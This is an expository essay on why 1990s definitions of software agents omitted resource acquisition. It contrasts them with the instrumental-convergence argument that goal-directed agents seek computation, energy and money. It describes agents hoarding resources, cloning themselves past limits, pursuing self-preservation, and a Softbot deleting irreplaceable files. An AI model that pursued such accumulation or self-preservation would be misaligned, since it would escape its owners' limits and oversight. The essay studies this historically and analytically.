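# Resource Acquisition and the 1990s Definitions of an Agent

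## Resources as limits and resources as goals

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, with some independence, to reach a goal. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the term in earnest in the late 1980s, and *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gave what became the best-known definition. It describes an agent as having autonomy (it runs without direct intervention), social ability (it communicates with other agents), reactivity (it responds in good time to changes around it) and proactiveness (it takes the initiative towards its goals). This definition does not include gaining resources, but in 2008 other researchers began to argue that almost any capable agent with a goal would try to gain resources such as computing power, energy and money, because these help with nearly every goal. Their claim is part of the wider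 thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals.

### Agents, goals and resources

The word "agent" has never had an agreed definition. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten existing definitions and added their own, which is broad enough to include both humans and thermostats. Thirty years later, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard definition. They sort agents along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Gaining resources is not one of these dimensions either.

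Writers on instrumental convergence usually have in mind agents more sophisticated than a thermostat. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents roughly as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A thermostat has a target temperature and runs on electricity, but it can only switch the heating on or off, and neither action brings in more electricity. An agent of Tarsney's kind compares different ways to achieve its goal, and one of them may begin with acquiring a useful resource.

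An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because reaching it helps with another goal. Someone who wants to see her sister in Canada will want a plane ticket and the money to buy it, but she will have no reason to want the ticket if her sister comes to visit her instead. Some instrumental goals serve many final ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which people do not normally have a "drive" to do, but which averts trouble that would get in the way of much else they want. When writers on instrumental convergence describe resources as a goal, they mean an instrumental goal, unlike that of a miser, who values money for itself.

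A resource is anything an agent uses up or occupies in order to act or reason. Most of the kinds are familiar from ordinary life:

- Time: the forty minutes left before the post office closes.
- Computation: the processing power that a laptop devotes to rendering a video, while every other program on it slows down.
- Memory: the storage on a phone that is too full to take another photograph.
- Energy: the charge in the battery of a robot vacuum cleaner.
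- Money: the prepaid balance from which a program buys map data, a fraction of a penny at a time.
- Access: a key, a library card, or a password that opens a database.

Other lists name different resources. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, note that the theory of computational complexity rests on a trade-off between two resources, computer time and memory space. They count computer time in elementary logical operations, so it is closer to "computation" in the list above than to hours on a clock. The two measures differ when there is more than one computer, because two identical machines perform twice as many operations in an hour as one does. In a March 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed the physical resources of space, time, matter and free energy (energy in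 a form that can do work). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds information, tools and human cooperation to the usual computation, energy and money.

An agent uses up money and battery charge, but it only occupies memory, machines and access. If it keeps a machine, it can go on benefiting from it for as long as the machine works. Nobody can store clock time or make more of it, but an agent short of time can get a deadline moved or, generally with the help of some other resource, get more done in each hour.

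### A fixed amount or an amount the agent can change

A household with £400 left for the month's food can treat that sum as fixed and look for the best meals it will buy. It can also treat the size of the budget as something to decide, and someone can take an extra shift at work to increase it. All the later questions about agents and resources depend on this difference.

In symbols, suppose that a plan $p$ has value $V(p)$ and needs an amount $r(p)$ of some resource. When the resource is a limit, the agent's problem is

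$$\max_p V(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(p) \le R,$$

where $R$ is a constant. Nothing the agent does can alter $R$. When the agent can gain the resource, the amount it holds changes from one step to the next:

$$R_{t+1} = R_t - c(a_t) + g(a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action taken at step $t$, $c$ is what that action uses up, and $g$ is what it brings in. If $g$ is zero for every available action, the agent can only ration what it started with, and the second problem becomes a version of the first.

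Whether a resource counts as a limit usually depends on the actions available to the agent, not on the resource itself. In a theoretical model, the theorist chooses those actions. A researcher who makes $R$ a constant has decided, before the agent reasons about anything, that the agent cannot gain more of the resource.

Much of the agent theory of the 1980s and 1990s treated resources as limits. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) calls agents "resource bounded", meaning that no agent, human or robot, can carry out arbitrarily large computations in a fixed time. Its everyday example treats cash as a limit too. Someone who plans to spend all her cash on lunch cannot consistently plan to buy a book with cash as well. She may still plan to buy the book, since she can pay by credit card, but the example does not consider her getting more cash.

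It is tempting to suppose that the two problems have the same moral, namely that more is better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows exactly where that holds. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies (complete rules for acting) that an agent can follow now, and let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that contains all of them and some new ones. Then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ \ge\ \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

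The symbol "sup" stands for the best value that the agent can attain or approach as closely as it likes. The inequality is hard to dispute, because an agent can always ignore extra options. But it requires that the old options stay available, keep their value and take no more to carry out than before. A relaxed limit can meet those conditions: if a stranger hands the household another £100, it can still afford every meal it could afford before. The extra shift does not meet them, because it takes up an evening that could have been spent cooking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that acquisition can consume time, change the environment or provoke responses from others, and that an agent has to count those effects when deciding whether a resource is worth acquiring.

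### Fetching what a plan needs and building up a stock

Even among agents that do acquire things, fetching a file is very different from amassing a fortune. Wooldridge and Jennings open their survey with imagined scenes from the future. In one, a personal digital assistant has already obtained a technical report from a file server because it expects the report to interest its user. The assistant acted on its own initiative, but it sought one particular item for one particular purpose, and nothing in the story suggests that it would go on to collect reports in general, or disk space to keep them on. This is plan-specific acquisition, which means getting a particular thing because the current plan needs it. The book-buyer of Bratman and colleagues does the same. Once she has decided to read a certain book today, she has to work out how to get it, from the library or from the shop, and that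 problem is solved when she has the book.

General accumulation means gaining broadly useful resources beyond those specified in the current plan. Omohundro's standard illustration, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Chess books and tutors would help it, but they are useful for little besides chess. The robot would also benefit from more computing power and from money to pay for the books and tutors, and both would be just as useful to a robot that proved theorems or sold insurance. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes resource acquisition in the founding papers on instrumental convergence as a generic instrument applicable across many ends.

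Plan-specific acquisition is better identified by whether the need ends when the plan has what it requires than by the kind of resource gained. A person who needs £12 for a particular book, earns £12 and stops has engaged in plan-specific acquisition, even though money is about as general as a resource can be. The distinction also bears on the 1990s definitions, because stockpiling computers is much less obviously an instance of proactiveness than fetching a report is.

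### An agent that processes documents

A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. An agent whose job is to process documents gets through 10 an hour on its one machine. It could stop processing for 20 hours to obtain a second, identical machine. With both machines, it would then process 20 documents an hour.

The agent's final goal concerns documents. The second machine is a resource that supplies computation, and the agent would occupy it without using it up. Obtaining it takes the agent time. If the agent sets out to obtain the machine, having it becomes an instrumental goal.

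If the designer deletes the 20-hour option, the agent has a single machine as a fixed limit and can decide only how to use it, such as which documents to process first. If the designer restores the option, the agent's goal, processing speed and inclination to take the initiative stay the same, but the number of machines now depends on what the agent does.

Acquiring the second machine is a mild case of general accumulation. An agent with one working machine already has everything it needs for the next document, and the second machine would be just as useful for translation or chess. If one of the documents were behind a password, asking its owner for the password would be plan-specific acquisition.

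The description so far does not settle whether the agent would take the 20 hours, because it does not specify the agent's planning horizon (the span of future time whose outcomes count in its choice) or whether the documents ever run out. A goal is satiable if the agent can fully meet it, after which more resources add nothing. Processing a fixed pile of documents is a satiable goal, unlike processing as many as possible. The example also favors acquisition more than most real situations do, because the second machine is certain to arrive and never breaks down, and nobody objects to the agent having it.

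### Two literatures and two questions

The first of the two literatures runs from about 1988 to 1996. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, mainstream AI researchers thought relatively little about building agents until the mid to late 1980s, but interest then grew fast, and the consultancy Ovum forecast that the agent technology industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion worldwide by 2000.

The paper by Bratman and colleagues appeared near the start of this period, and Franklin and Graesser's collection of definitions near its end. Work from these years did discuss resources. Rao and Georgeff (1995), for instance, treated them as limits on deliberation. They worked on agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions, and saw these attitudes as critical to good performance under such limits.

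The second literature begins with *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro posted online in November 2007 and published in conference proceedings in February 2008. Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual formulation in 2012. Philosophers still disagree about how much it predicts. Tarsney concludes that the version about power contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction unless one knows something substantive about the agent's final goals.

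In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. That is close to proactiveness, yet he derived the pursuit of resources from it, while the 1995 definition does not mention resources.

The omission need not be a contradiction, because a definition can leave out what follows from it. The definition of a triangle does not mention that its angles add up to 180 degrees, although in plane geometry they must. The historical question is why the 1990s definitions left out gaining more resources, when the researchers who wrote them knew that agents run short of time and memory. The logical question is whether an agent that is autonomous and proactive in the 1995 sense will therefore seek resources, or whether that conclusion needs further assumptions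 about the agent's goal, its planning horizon and the actions open to it.

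## What the 1990s definitions require and why resources are missing

Wooldridge and Jennings intended their definition to be uncontroversial. They repeated computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. They thought the field could manage without an agreed answer, but worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term if nobody discussed it. So they described what people in many parts of computing already meant by the word, and called this the weak notion of agency.

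### The weak notion of agency

The weak notion covers hardware and, more usually, software that has autonomy, social ability, reactivity and proactiveness. An autonomous agent runs without direct intervention and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state. A social agent interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of agent-communication language. A reactive agent responds "in a timely fashion" to its environment, which may be the physical world, a user, other agents or the internet. A proactive agent does more than respond, and can "exhibit goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative".

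None of these properties requires an agent to gain resources, though two bear on resources indirectly. A timely response must come before a time limit runs out, and control over internal state includes control over what the agent keeps in its memory. Proactiveness requires taking the initiative towards a goal but doesn't specify the goal. A calendar program that notices a clash between two meetings and proposes a new time meets this requirement, and it needs only the computer it already runs on.

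Wooldridge and Jennings contrast this with a stronger notion, common among AI researchers, in which an agent also has states normally attributed to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They also list four attributes "sometimes discussed" in connection with agents. Mobility is the ability to move around an electronic network. Veracity is the assumption that an agent will not knowingly pass on false information. Benevolence is the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so each always tries to do what others ask. Rationality is, roughly, the assumption that an agent will act to achieve its goals and will not act in ways that prevent it from achieving them, as far as its beliefs permit.

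Rationality comes closest to the later argument about resources, but the 1995 version requires little of an agent. The document-processing agent of the previous section could stop work for 20 hours to obtain a second machine. If it keeps working with one machine instead, it still acts to achieve its goal and does nothing to prevent itself from achieving it. It is therefore rational in the 1995 sense whether or not it obtains the second machine.

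Wooldridge and Jennings noted in an earlier workshop survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, that researchers often used "rationality" in a stronger sense, to mean maximising performance against some "valuation function". An agent that maximises the number of documents processed would have to weigh fetching the machine against carrying on. But Wooldridge and Jennings rejected autonomy plus rationality as a test of agenthood for a reason unrelated to resources, which was that a transistor would pass it.

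The same survey considers one criterion that involves resources. Yoav Shoham, another AI researcher, had suggested that people in AI often reserve "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps reason explicitly. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that such agents must have significant, though finite, computational resources. They dropped the condition because it would exclude Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressive tasks without being high-level in Shoham's sense. Even this condition would have required only that an agent have computing power, not that it acquire any.

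### Franklin and Graesser's collection

Of the ten definitions that Franklin and Graesser compared a year later, one is from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Five came from Pattie Maes, Lenny Foner and Michael Coen at MIT, Barbara Hayes-Roth at Stanford and José Brustoloni at Carnegie Mellon. Three came from the companies IBM, Crystaliz (which worked on mobile agents) and Apple (which developed a system called KidSim). The tenth is the weak notion.

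| Definition | What it requires of an agent |
|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors |
| Maes | Sensing and acting autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and so achieving the goals or tasks it was designed for |
| KidSim | Being persistent software dedicated to a specific purpose |
| Hayes-Roth | Continuously perceiving, acting and reasoning |
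| IBM | Carrying out operations for a user or another program with some independence, using some knowledge of the user's goals |
| Crystaliz | Executing autonomously and reasoning about a particular domain |
| Coen | Engaging in dialogues, and negotiating and coordinating the transfer of information |
| Foner | Autonomy, dialogue with the user, trustworthiness, and coping gracefully with misunderstandings |
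| Brustoloni | Autonomous, purposeful action in the real world, with timely responses to outside events |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Autonomy, social ability, reactivity and proactiveness |
| Franklin and Graesser | Being part of an environment, sensing it and acting on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later |

No row mentions gaining resources, but a list from outside the collection comes closer. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) gathered the qualities that researchers had proposed as desirable in an agent. One was being "communicative", meaning able to talk to other agents, including people, to obtain information or enlist their help. If information and human cooperation count as resources, as they do in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, this should count as gaining resources. It is still plan-specific acquisition,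 because the agent wants the information or help for a goal it is already pursuing.

Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires that what an agent does now affects what it will sense later. A thermostat qualifies because switching on the heating changes the temperature it will next detect. Resource acquisition is similar, except that what the agent does now affects what it will be able to do later. The definition covers an agent that buys a second machine, since it will sense the machine afterwards, but it equally covers an agent that only turns its camera to the left.

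### Telling agents from programs

Neither paper comments on the absence of resources where it defines an agent. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what the authors were trying to do and the systems available to them.

Franklin and Graesser were trying to separate agents from ordinary programs. Their article opens with a friend's objection that autonomous agents sound just like computer programs. They then test definitions on a payroll program. Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. IBM's "some degree of independence" might cover a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. Franklin and Graesser wonder whether even the weak notion covers a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language. Their own definition excludes the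 payroll program because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it stops after each run until somebody calls it again.

Gaining resources would have worked badly as a test of this kind. A word processor gets more memory from the operating system when its user opens a long file, so it would have passed, but nobody in 1996 wanted to call it an agent for that. An email assistant that sorted messages on the machine it already had would have failed, although people did want to call such programs agents.

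The purpose of the definitions is therefore a good explanation for what they leave out. It doesn't explain why Franklin and Graesser never mention, anywhere else in their article, that agents might go on to seek resources. The kind of agent people were building at the time seems more relevant to that omission.

### Small assistants and the way they planned

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came directly from the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs did. Many of the examples were modest assistants, such as the agents Maes worked on, which learned to handle email, filter news and schedule meetings.

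The University of Washington's Internet Softbot ("software robot") was more ambitious. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how a user stated a goal and the Softbot worked out which Unix commands and internet services would achieve it. In one example, the user asks it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The Softbot had to find out which Mitchell the user meant, locate the memos and choose a way to send them.

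It did this with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Each action had a description listing its preconditions and effects. When a useful action had an unmet precondition, the planner made that precondition a new goal. For example, a directory service called netfind could supply a person's email address, but only if the Softbot already had the person's city or institution. If it had neither, the Softbot would first search bibliographic databases for a technical report by the person, take the institution from the report, and then go back to netfind. When asked to print a file on any free printer in the building, it would check printers one at a time until it found an idle one.

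The Softbot was thus proactive and did acquire things, but only to fill gaps in a plan. No action's preconditions included a spare computer or a store of addresses that might be useful next month, so the planner had no reason to seek either. Nobody needed to forbid general accumulation because the planning method did not produce it.

The planner's standard of success had the same effect. Weld and Etzioni explain in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) that their agent would accept any plan that achieved its goal within its constraints. An agent looking for the best plan would, in the worst case, have to examine all of them. An agent that stops at the first adequate plan has little reason to acquire a resource that would make a better plan possible. The Softbot also had little time to benefit from acquiring resources, because by 1995 it rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed rebooting.

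Wooldridge and Jennings saw part of this limitation. They wrote that most work in AI assumed an agent had a single, well-defined goal. They argued that a really autonomous and proactive agent would have to generate its own goals when the situation demanded it or an opportunity arose, but they could cite only preliminary work on the problem. Such an agent might well decide to build up a stock of something useful, though they did not raise this possibility, at least in presenting the problem.

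Small assistants cannot be the whole explanation, because Franklin and Graesser also had in mind humans, most other animals, mobile robots and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research. Animals spend much of their lives looking for food, and some robots of the period recharged themselves, so Franklin and Graesser had examples of agents that gather resources. But they wanted one definition for the broadest class of agents, so it could not require anything a thermostat cannot do.

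### Who supplied the resources

"Agent" has an older meaning in which the resources an agent uses belong to somebody else. Franklin and Graesser distinguish one who acts from one who acts in place of another with permission. Etzioni and Weld chose the second meaning, defining an agent as "someone who acts on your behalf", loosely like a travel agent or an insurance agent. A travel agent books the flight with the client's money. If the money runs out, the agent would normally ask the client, and would be in trouble for quietly building up a reserve from clients' deposits.

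Wooldridge and Jennings suggest thinking of an agent as "a kind of UNIX-like software process". On a Unix computer, the operating system divides processor time and memory among the running processes. A process can request more memory, but the operating system grants or denies the request. Someone who thinks of agents this way will naturally regard supplying resources as the host system's responsibility.

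Both of these are suggestive analogies, but Telescript offers stronger evidence because its designers wrote down who controlled which resource. Telescript was a programming system from General Magic that let an agent move between computers in the middle of its work. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes an agent that travels to a ticket seller's computer to get theatre tickets, then to a florist's to order roses for the same evening, and then returns home.

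Every Telescript agent carried a permit. The permit could grant the right to use a particular instruction, such as the one for creating further agents. It could also limit the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it used. An agent could read its permit but could not increase what the permit granted. Telescript blocked any attempt to use a forbidden instruction and destroyed any agent that tried to exceed a numerical limit.

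Three parties could each issue a permit: the agent's owner, the operator of the place it was visiting, and the operator of the surrounding region of the network. The agent could use only as much as all three allowed, so its limit for any one resource was

$$R = \min(R_{\text{owner}},\ R_{\text{place}},\ R_{\text{region}}).$$

Suppose that the owner allows 600 units of computation, the place 300 and the region 1,000. The agent's limit is the lowest of the three, 300. If the agent moves to a place in the same region that allows 900, its limit rises to 600. An agent could therefore raise its limit by moving to a place that allowed more, but never above what its owner had allowed. It could not get more by copying itself, because it had to share its allowance with any agents it created.

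This is the fixed budget described in the previous section, enforced by software, and White's sample program shows how a programmer handled it. A shopping agent travels to a warehouse, checks a product's price and, if necessary, waits for it to fall. Before leaving, the agent limits itself to 90% of its allotted time and computation, so that it can use the other 10% to return if the trip takes longer than expected. The agent plans its use of resources, but only by rationing what it has been given.

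Telescript had permits by December 1994, when Johnson (1994), *Info on Telescript*, forwarded Ashley McClenaghan's summary of the system to a mailing list. McClenaghan considered secure permits crucial for stopping agents from exhausting resources or cloning themselves until something crashed. Few people can have seen Telescript agents do this, since few sites were running the necessary software even in May 1995, according to Etzioni and Weld.

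Telescript shows that the host supplied the resources in at least one prominent system, and that designers of the time could imagine an agent taking more than its share. White attributes the danger to "ill-programmed or ill-intentioned agents", meaning agents with a bug or a malicious owner. Omohundro's later argument concerns an agent that has neither, and gathers resources because it is good at pursuing its goal. If other designers thought as White did, they would have seen resource-seeking as a fault to guard against, and people do not usually put faults into a definition. This is an inference from one company's white paper, but it fits the rules that other researchers proposed for agents.

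### Rules against using too much

Web spiders, programs that follow links from page to page and record what they find, were causing this kind of trouble by the mid-1990s. Eichmann, in *Ethical Web Agents*, counted only twenty-odd documented spiders, but many of them already failed to control how fast they fetched documents or how often they repeated a request. Some got stuck in endless loops of links. These faults overloaded servers and added traffic to the whole network.

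Eichmann had some sympathy with both sides because he ran a spider, which had mapped about 36,000 web documents in its February 1994 run. He described how Martijn Koster, whose own server was affected, wrote guidelines asking spider authors to consider whether the world needed another spider, test theirs locally, limit its speed and fetch only what they could handle. A companion standard let server operators post a file listing the areas spiders should avoid. Compliance was voluntary, because the spider had to look for the file and obey it. Telescript, in contrast, enforced its limits whether or not the agent's author cooperated.

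Eichmann added to these his own principles for agents that provide a service, such as a search index. Moderation meant suiting the pace of requests to the capacity of the server and the network, respect meant observing the restrictions that server operators had set, and authority meant keeping the service accurate and up to date. He pointed out that moderation and respect limit what a spider does, whereas pursuing authority broadens it. An index of the whole web is never complete or current for long, so there is always a reason for its spider to fetch more.

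That observation is close to the instrumental-convergence argument, because Eichmann argued that the agent's proper task creates pressure for more resources, even without a bug or ill will. But the spider in his account only uses other people's bandwidth. It does not try to obtain its own servers or secure its future supply, and his remedy was to balance the principles against one another.

Etzioni and Weld proposed four rules for their Softbot. It should be safe (refusing to make destructive changes), tidy (restoring the world as closely as possible to its original state), thrifty (limiting its use of valuable resources) and vigilant (blocking human actions with unintended consequences). They acknowledged that this work was preliminary and not yet implemented.

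Weld and Etzioni worked out safety and tidiness in detail. A safety constraint specifies a condition $C$, and no action in the plan may make $C$ false where it was true at the start. The agent must refuse any order it can't carry out without violating the constraint. A tidiness constraint is weaker, because it applies only once the plan is finished and the user's goal overrides it if the two conflict. The planner can test for violations of either kind by looking at the effects of individual actions.

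Thrift did not fit this scheme, and they left it among the remaining challenges. They had no doubt about its importance, writing that "squandering resources clearly constitutes harm". But an agent has to break some eggs to make an omelette, so an outright ban on consumption would not do. They suggested marking valuable resources with a "min-consume" constraint, under which the agent would use as little as possible. If $P_G$ is the set of plans that achieve the goal $G$, and $r(p)$ is the amount of the resource that plan $p$ needs, the agent must solve

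$$\min_{p \in P_G} r(p).$$

An agent cannot settle this by checking one action at a time. It may have to examine every plan that achieves the goal to find the one that uses the fewest resources, and Weld and Etzioni designed their planner to avoid that kind of search.

In the formula, Weld and Etzioni also treat the goal as fixed and have the agent reduce the resources it uses to reach it. No term covers resources the agent might acquire. Tidiness would do more than thrift to prevent accumulation. If the tidiness constraint covered the ownership of computers, an agent that had obtained a second machine for a job would have to give it back afterwards, unless the job required keeping it. Weld and Etzioni had smaller matters in mind, such as recompressing files after searching them.

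Both papers give an example of an agent doing harm to gain a resource. A user orders the Softbot to reduce disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. This is not instrumental resource acquisition, because free disk space is the goal the user set. It would have been if the Softbot had deleted the files to make room for some other task, without an order to free any space.

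### The assumption that agents are benevolent

A last possible explanation is that researchers assumed agents were benevolent, in the sense that Wooldridge and Jennings took from a 1985 paper by Rosenschein and Genesereth. If agents have no conflicting goals and always try to do what others ask, nobody needs to worry about one of them hoarding computers.

This is the weakest of the explanations, because Wooldridge and Jennings list benevolence only among the optional attributes, and plenty of work did not assume it. Telescript's designers planned for malicious agents. Jennings had compared his system for managing electricity transport with agents that behaved selfishly. Etzioni and Weld thought a good agent should sometimes refuse a request, whereas a benevolent agent always tries to do what it is asked.

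Benevolence would not prevent resource acquisition. An obliging document-processing agent might fetch the second machine because its user wanted as many documents processed as possible. Benevolence would prevent the later conflict, since the agent would hand the machine over if another agent needed it more. The assumption of benevolence could have made resource acquisition look harmless to those who held it, but it gave them no reason to rule it out.

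### Whether the omission outlasted the 1990s

If the circumstances of the 1990s caused the omission, it should have disappeared as they changed. Lassiter and Bent wrote long after Omohundro and Bostrom, but did not include resource acquisition in their five dimensions. One later example is weak evidence, but it favours the explanation based on the definitions' purpose over those based on small assistants, hosts and benevolence. Lassiter and Bent, like Franklin and Graesser, wanted to sort systems into kinds, and a behaviour that only some agents show is of little use for deciding what counts as an agent.

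## 1990s research in which agents did seek resources

The definitions left out resource acquisition, but some research of the period studied it directly. In Brussels, roboticists built machines that had to work for their electricity. Other researchers analysed how agents depend on one another for what their plans require, or had programs bid against each other for processor time. Omohundro later argued that having a goal is enough to make an agent seek resources, so it matters whether these agents sought resources because of their goals or because of something their designers had added.

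### Robots that worked for their electricity

Around 1990, Luc Steels of the University of Brussels and David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist, set out to rebuild the light-seeking robot "turtles" of the early cybernetician Grey Walter. In *Intelligence with Representation*, Steels describes robots made from Lego, each with a battery, a way to monitor its charge, and a charging rod on top. A light marked the charging station. A robot drove forward and steered towards the light until it reached the station, usually after bouncing off the sides once or twice. It then sat still until its battery was full or the station ran out of energy.

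At first, a robot had no reason to leave the station, because it could run forever if it stayed there. Steels and McFarland therefore added lamps, placed inside boxes, that drew on the same energy supply. While a robot stayed in the station, the lamps left it less and less energy. If it drove out and pushed against a box, the lamp dimmed and more energy flowed into the station for its next visit.

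The lamps later recovered, so the robots had to keep returning to them. Steels adds in *The origins of intelligence in artificial systems* that the robots competed for the energy in the station, although he had arranged the experiment so that no robot could survive alone. Constructor University's page on the experiment, *Robot Ecosystem*, describes the lamps as "a kind of working task which is paid in energy".

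The robots fought the lamps without being explicitly programmed to. A robot steered towards the infrared light from a box, hit the box, backed away because of its obstacle-avoidance routine, and then steered towards the light again, repeating this until the lamp dimmed. The designers did, however, build in the drive for energy. They gave each robot a "charging-motivation" variable that rose as the battery ran down and made the robot respond more strongly to the station's light. This is more like hunger than like working out that a full battery would be useful, and the robot had no further goal that a full battery could serve.

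The robots also adjusted how much they worked. A robot that could not get enough energy worked slightly more in the next cycle. One that filled its battery and left energy in the station worked slightly less, rather than building up a larger store.

When two robots followed this rule together, they sometimes shared the work equally, but sometimes one did twice as much as the other. Steels explains how this could begin by chance. If robot A worked slightly less, robot B found less energy and worked more. That left more energy for A, which then worked even less. A had no plan to exploit B. The imbalance was limited because A would also have run out of energy if B had stopped working.

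Steels made this kind of self-support central to what an agent is. In *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence*, Steels (1994) defined success in his field as building physical agents "capable of maximizing their own self-preservation" in a changing environment. In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, published the same year as Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, Steels (1995) related intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. An email assistant could satisfy the weak notion of agency while relying on its host computer for everything and doing nothing to maintain itself.

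"Maximizing" seems too strong for what the Brussels robots did, since they stopped charging when their batteries were full. A robot that really maximised its self-preservation would have had reason to get a spare battery or to disable the lamps for good. Accumulation therefore follows from Steels's standard more clearly than it appeared in his robots' behaviour.

A later experiment, described in *Discovering the competitors* (Steels, 1996), left more for the robot to learn. A program generated and tested variations in the robot's behaviour in a model of this environment. The robot had to discover that it needed to fight the lamps to survive, because dimming them gave it energy. The experimenter still chose survival as the measure of success.

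### Alternating between work and refuelling

A useful robot also has a job to do for its owner, and it cannot usually do that job while it recharges. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, studied how a robot should alternate between the two. They used a simple rule based on cue and deficit. A deficit is how far the robot has fallen short of something it needs, and a cue is how available that thing appears to be. In its simplest form, the rule gives each activity $i$ a strength

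$$T_i = c_i \times d_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cue and $d_i$ the deficit, and the robot does whatever has the highest strength.

Suppose a robot's battery is 60% empty and the charging station is far enough away that its cue is 0.5. Recharging then has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the robot's work has a strength of 0.36, it keeps working. It will turn back once the battery is more than 72% empty, or earlier if it passes close enough to the station to raise the cue. The robot therefore recharges opportunistically, but its designer has decided in advance that an empty battery is a deficit.

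Spending too long on acquisition can be as bad as spending too little. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, describes a robot that collects soda cans and sits at its charging station for so long that it can never catch up with the cans that have piled up. The chapter calls this an "irrecoverable deficit" and says a self-sufficient agent is one that can avoid such deficits, so this robot is not self-sufficient even though its battery is full.

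A little arithmetic shows how narrow the acceptable range can be. Let $f$ be the share of its time that the robot spends working. It uses $d$ units of energy per hour of work and gains $g$ per hour of charging. It collects $k$ cans per hour of work, while people leave $a$ new cans every hour. Ignoring travel, it can keep up with both the battery and the cans only if

$$\frac{a}{k} \ \le\ f \ \le\ \frac{g}{g+d}.$$

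If $d$ is 10, $g$ is 30, $k$ is 20 and $a$ is 12, the robot must work between 60% and 75% of the time. If people started leaving 16 cans an hour, it would have to work at least 80% of the time, which no schedule could achieve because the maximum is still 75%. A faster charger would then be useful, but these models generally gave a robot no way to get one.

Researchers in this tradition often used "autonomy" differently from Wooldridge and Jennings. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) observe in *Autonomy* that in robotics the word often referred to a machine's self-sufficiency at a task. Rodney Brooks, for example, used it for untethered robots, which carried all their energy and computing power on board. Even in this sense, a robot could be autonomous without being able to recharge its battery.

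### Depending on others for what a plan needs

A later version of the Brussels experiment included a camera, called the "head", that could not move to the charging station and so had to cooperate with the robots that could. Meanwhile, researchers on multi-agent systems were developing a general theory of such cases. Cristiano Castelfranchi had written about power among agents in 1990 and, with Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta, about dependence in 1992. *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (Sichman, Conte and colleagues, 1994) built on this work by giving agents a way to reason about which other agents they depended on.

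The central definitions appear again in Sichman and Demazeau (1995), *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*. They accept Wooldridge and Jennings's view that an autonomous agent operates without direct intervention, but think it unreasonable to suppose that such an agent is also "auto-sufficient", meaning that it can perform every action and controls every resource its plan requires. They then define more specific kinds of autonomy, always relative to a goal and a set of plans for reaching it. Let $P_g$ be the set of plans for goal $g$, $R(p)$ the resources that plan $p$ needs, and $R_i$ the resources that agent $i$ has. The agent is resource-autonomous for $g$ if

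$$\exists\, p \in P_g \ \text{ such that } \ R(p) \subseteq R_i,$$

or in words, if it already has everything that at least one of the plans needs. Action autonomy has the same form, with the actions the agent can perform in place of resources. An agent with both is socially autonomous for that goal.

Taken literally, the combined definition can be met by two different plans, even if the agent can carry out neither. Suppose a woman wants to get to the next village. She can drive but has no car, and she owns a bicycle but cannot ride it. She is action-autonomous because of the driving plan and resource-autonomous because of the cycling plan, so she counts as socially autonomous for a journey she cannot make. The definition would need to require that a single plan meet both conditions.

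Resource autonomy also concerns what an agent has, not what it seeks. An agent starts seeking when it finds that it lacks something. In Sichman and Demazeau's mechanism, an agent first checks whether it can carry out one of its own plans alone. If it cannot, it looks for agents that could help, preferably one that also needs its help for the same goal. Their example is a PhD student who can fill in his university registration form but needs his advisor's signature. The advisor also wants the student registered, because he needs the student's help with research.

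The signature is an action, which is typical of the mechanism. Sichman and Demazeau define resource autonomy and dependence on resources, but they considered only dependence on actions when they worked out how agents relate to one another. Most of their detailed analysis therefore leaves resources out.

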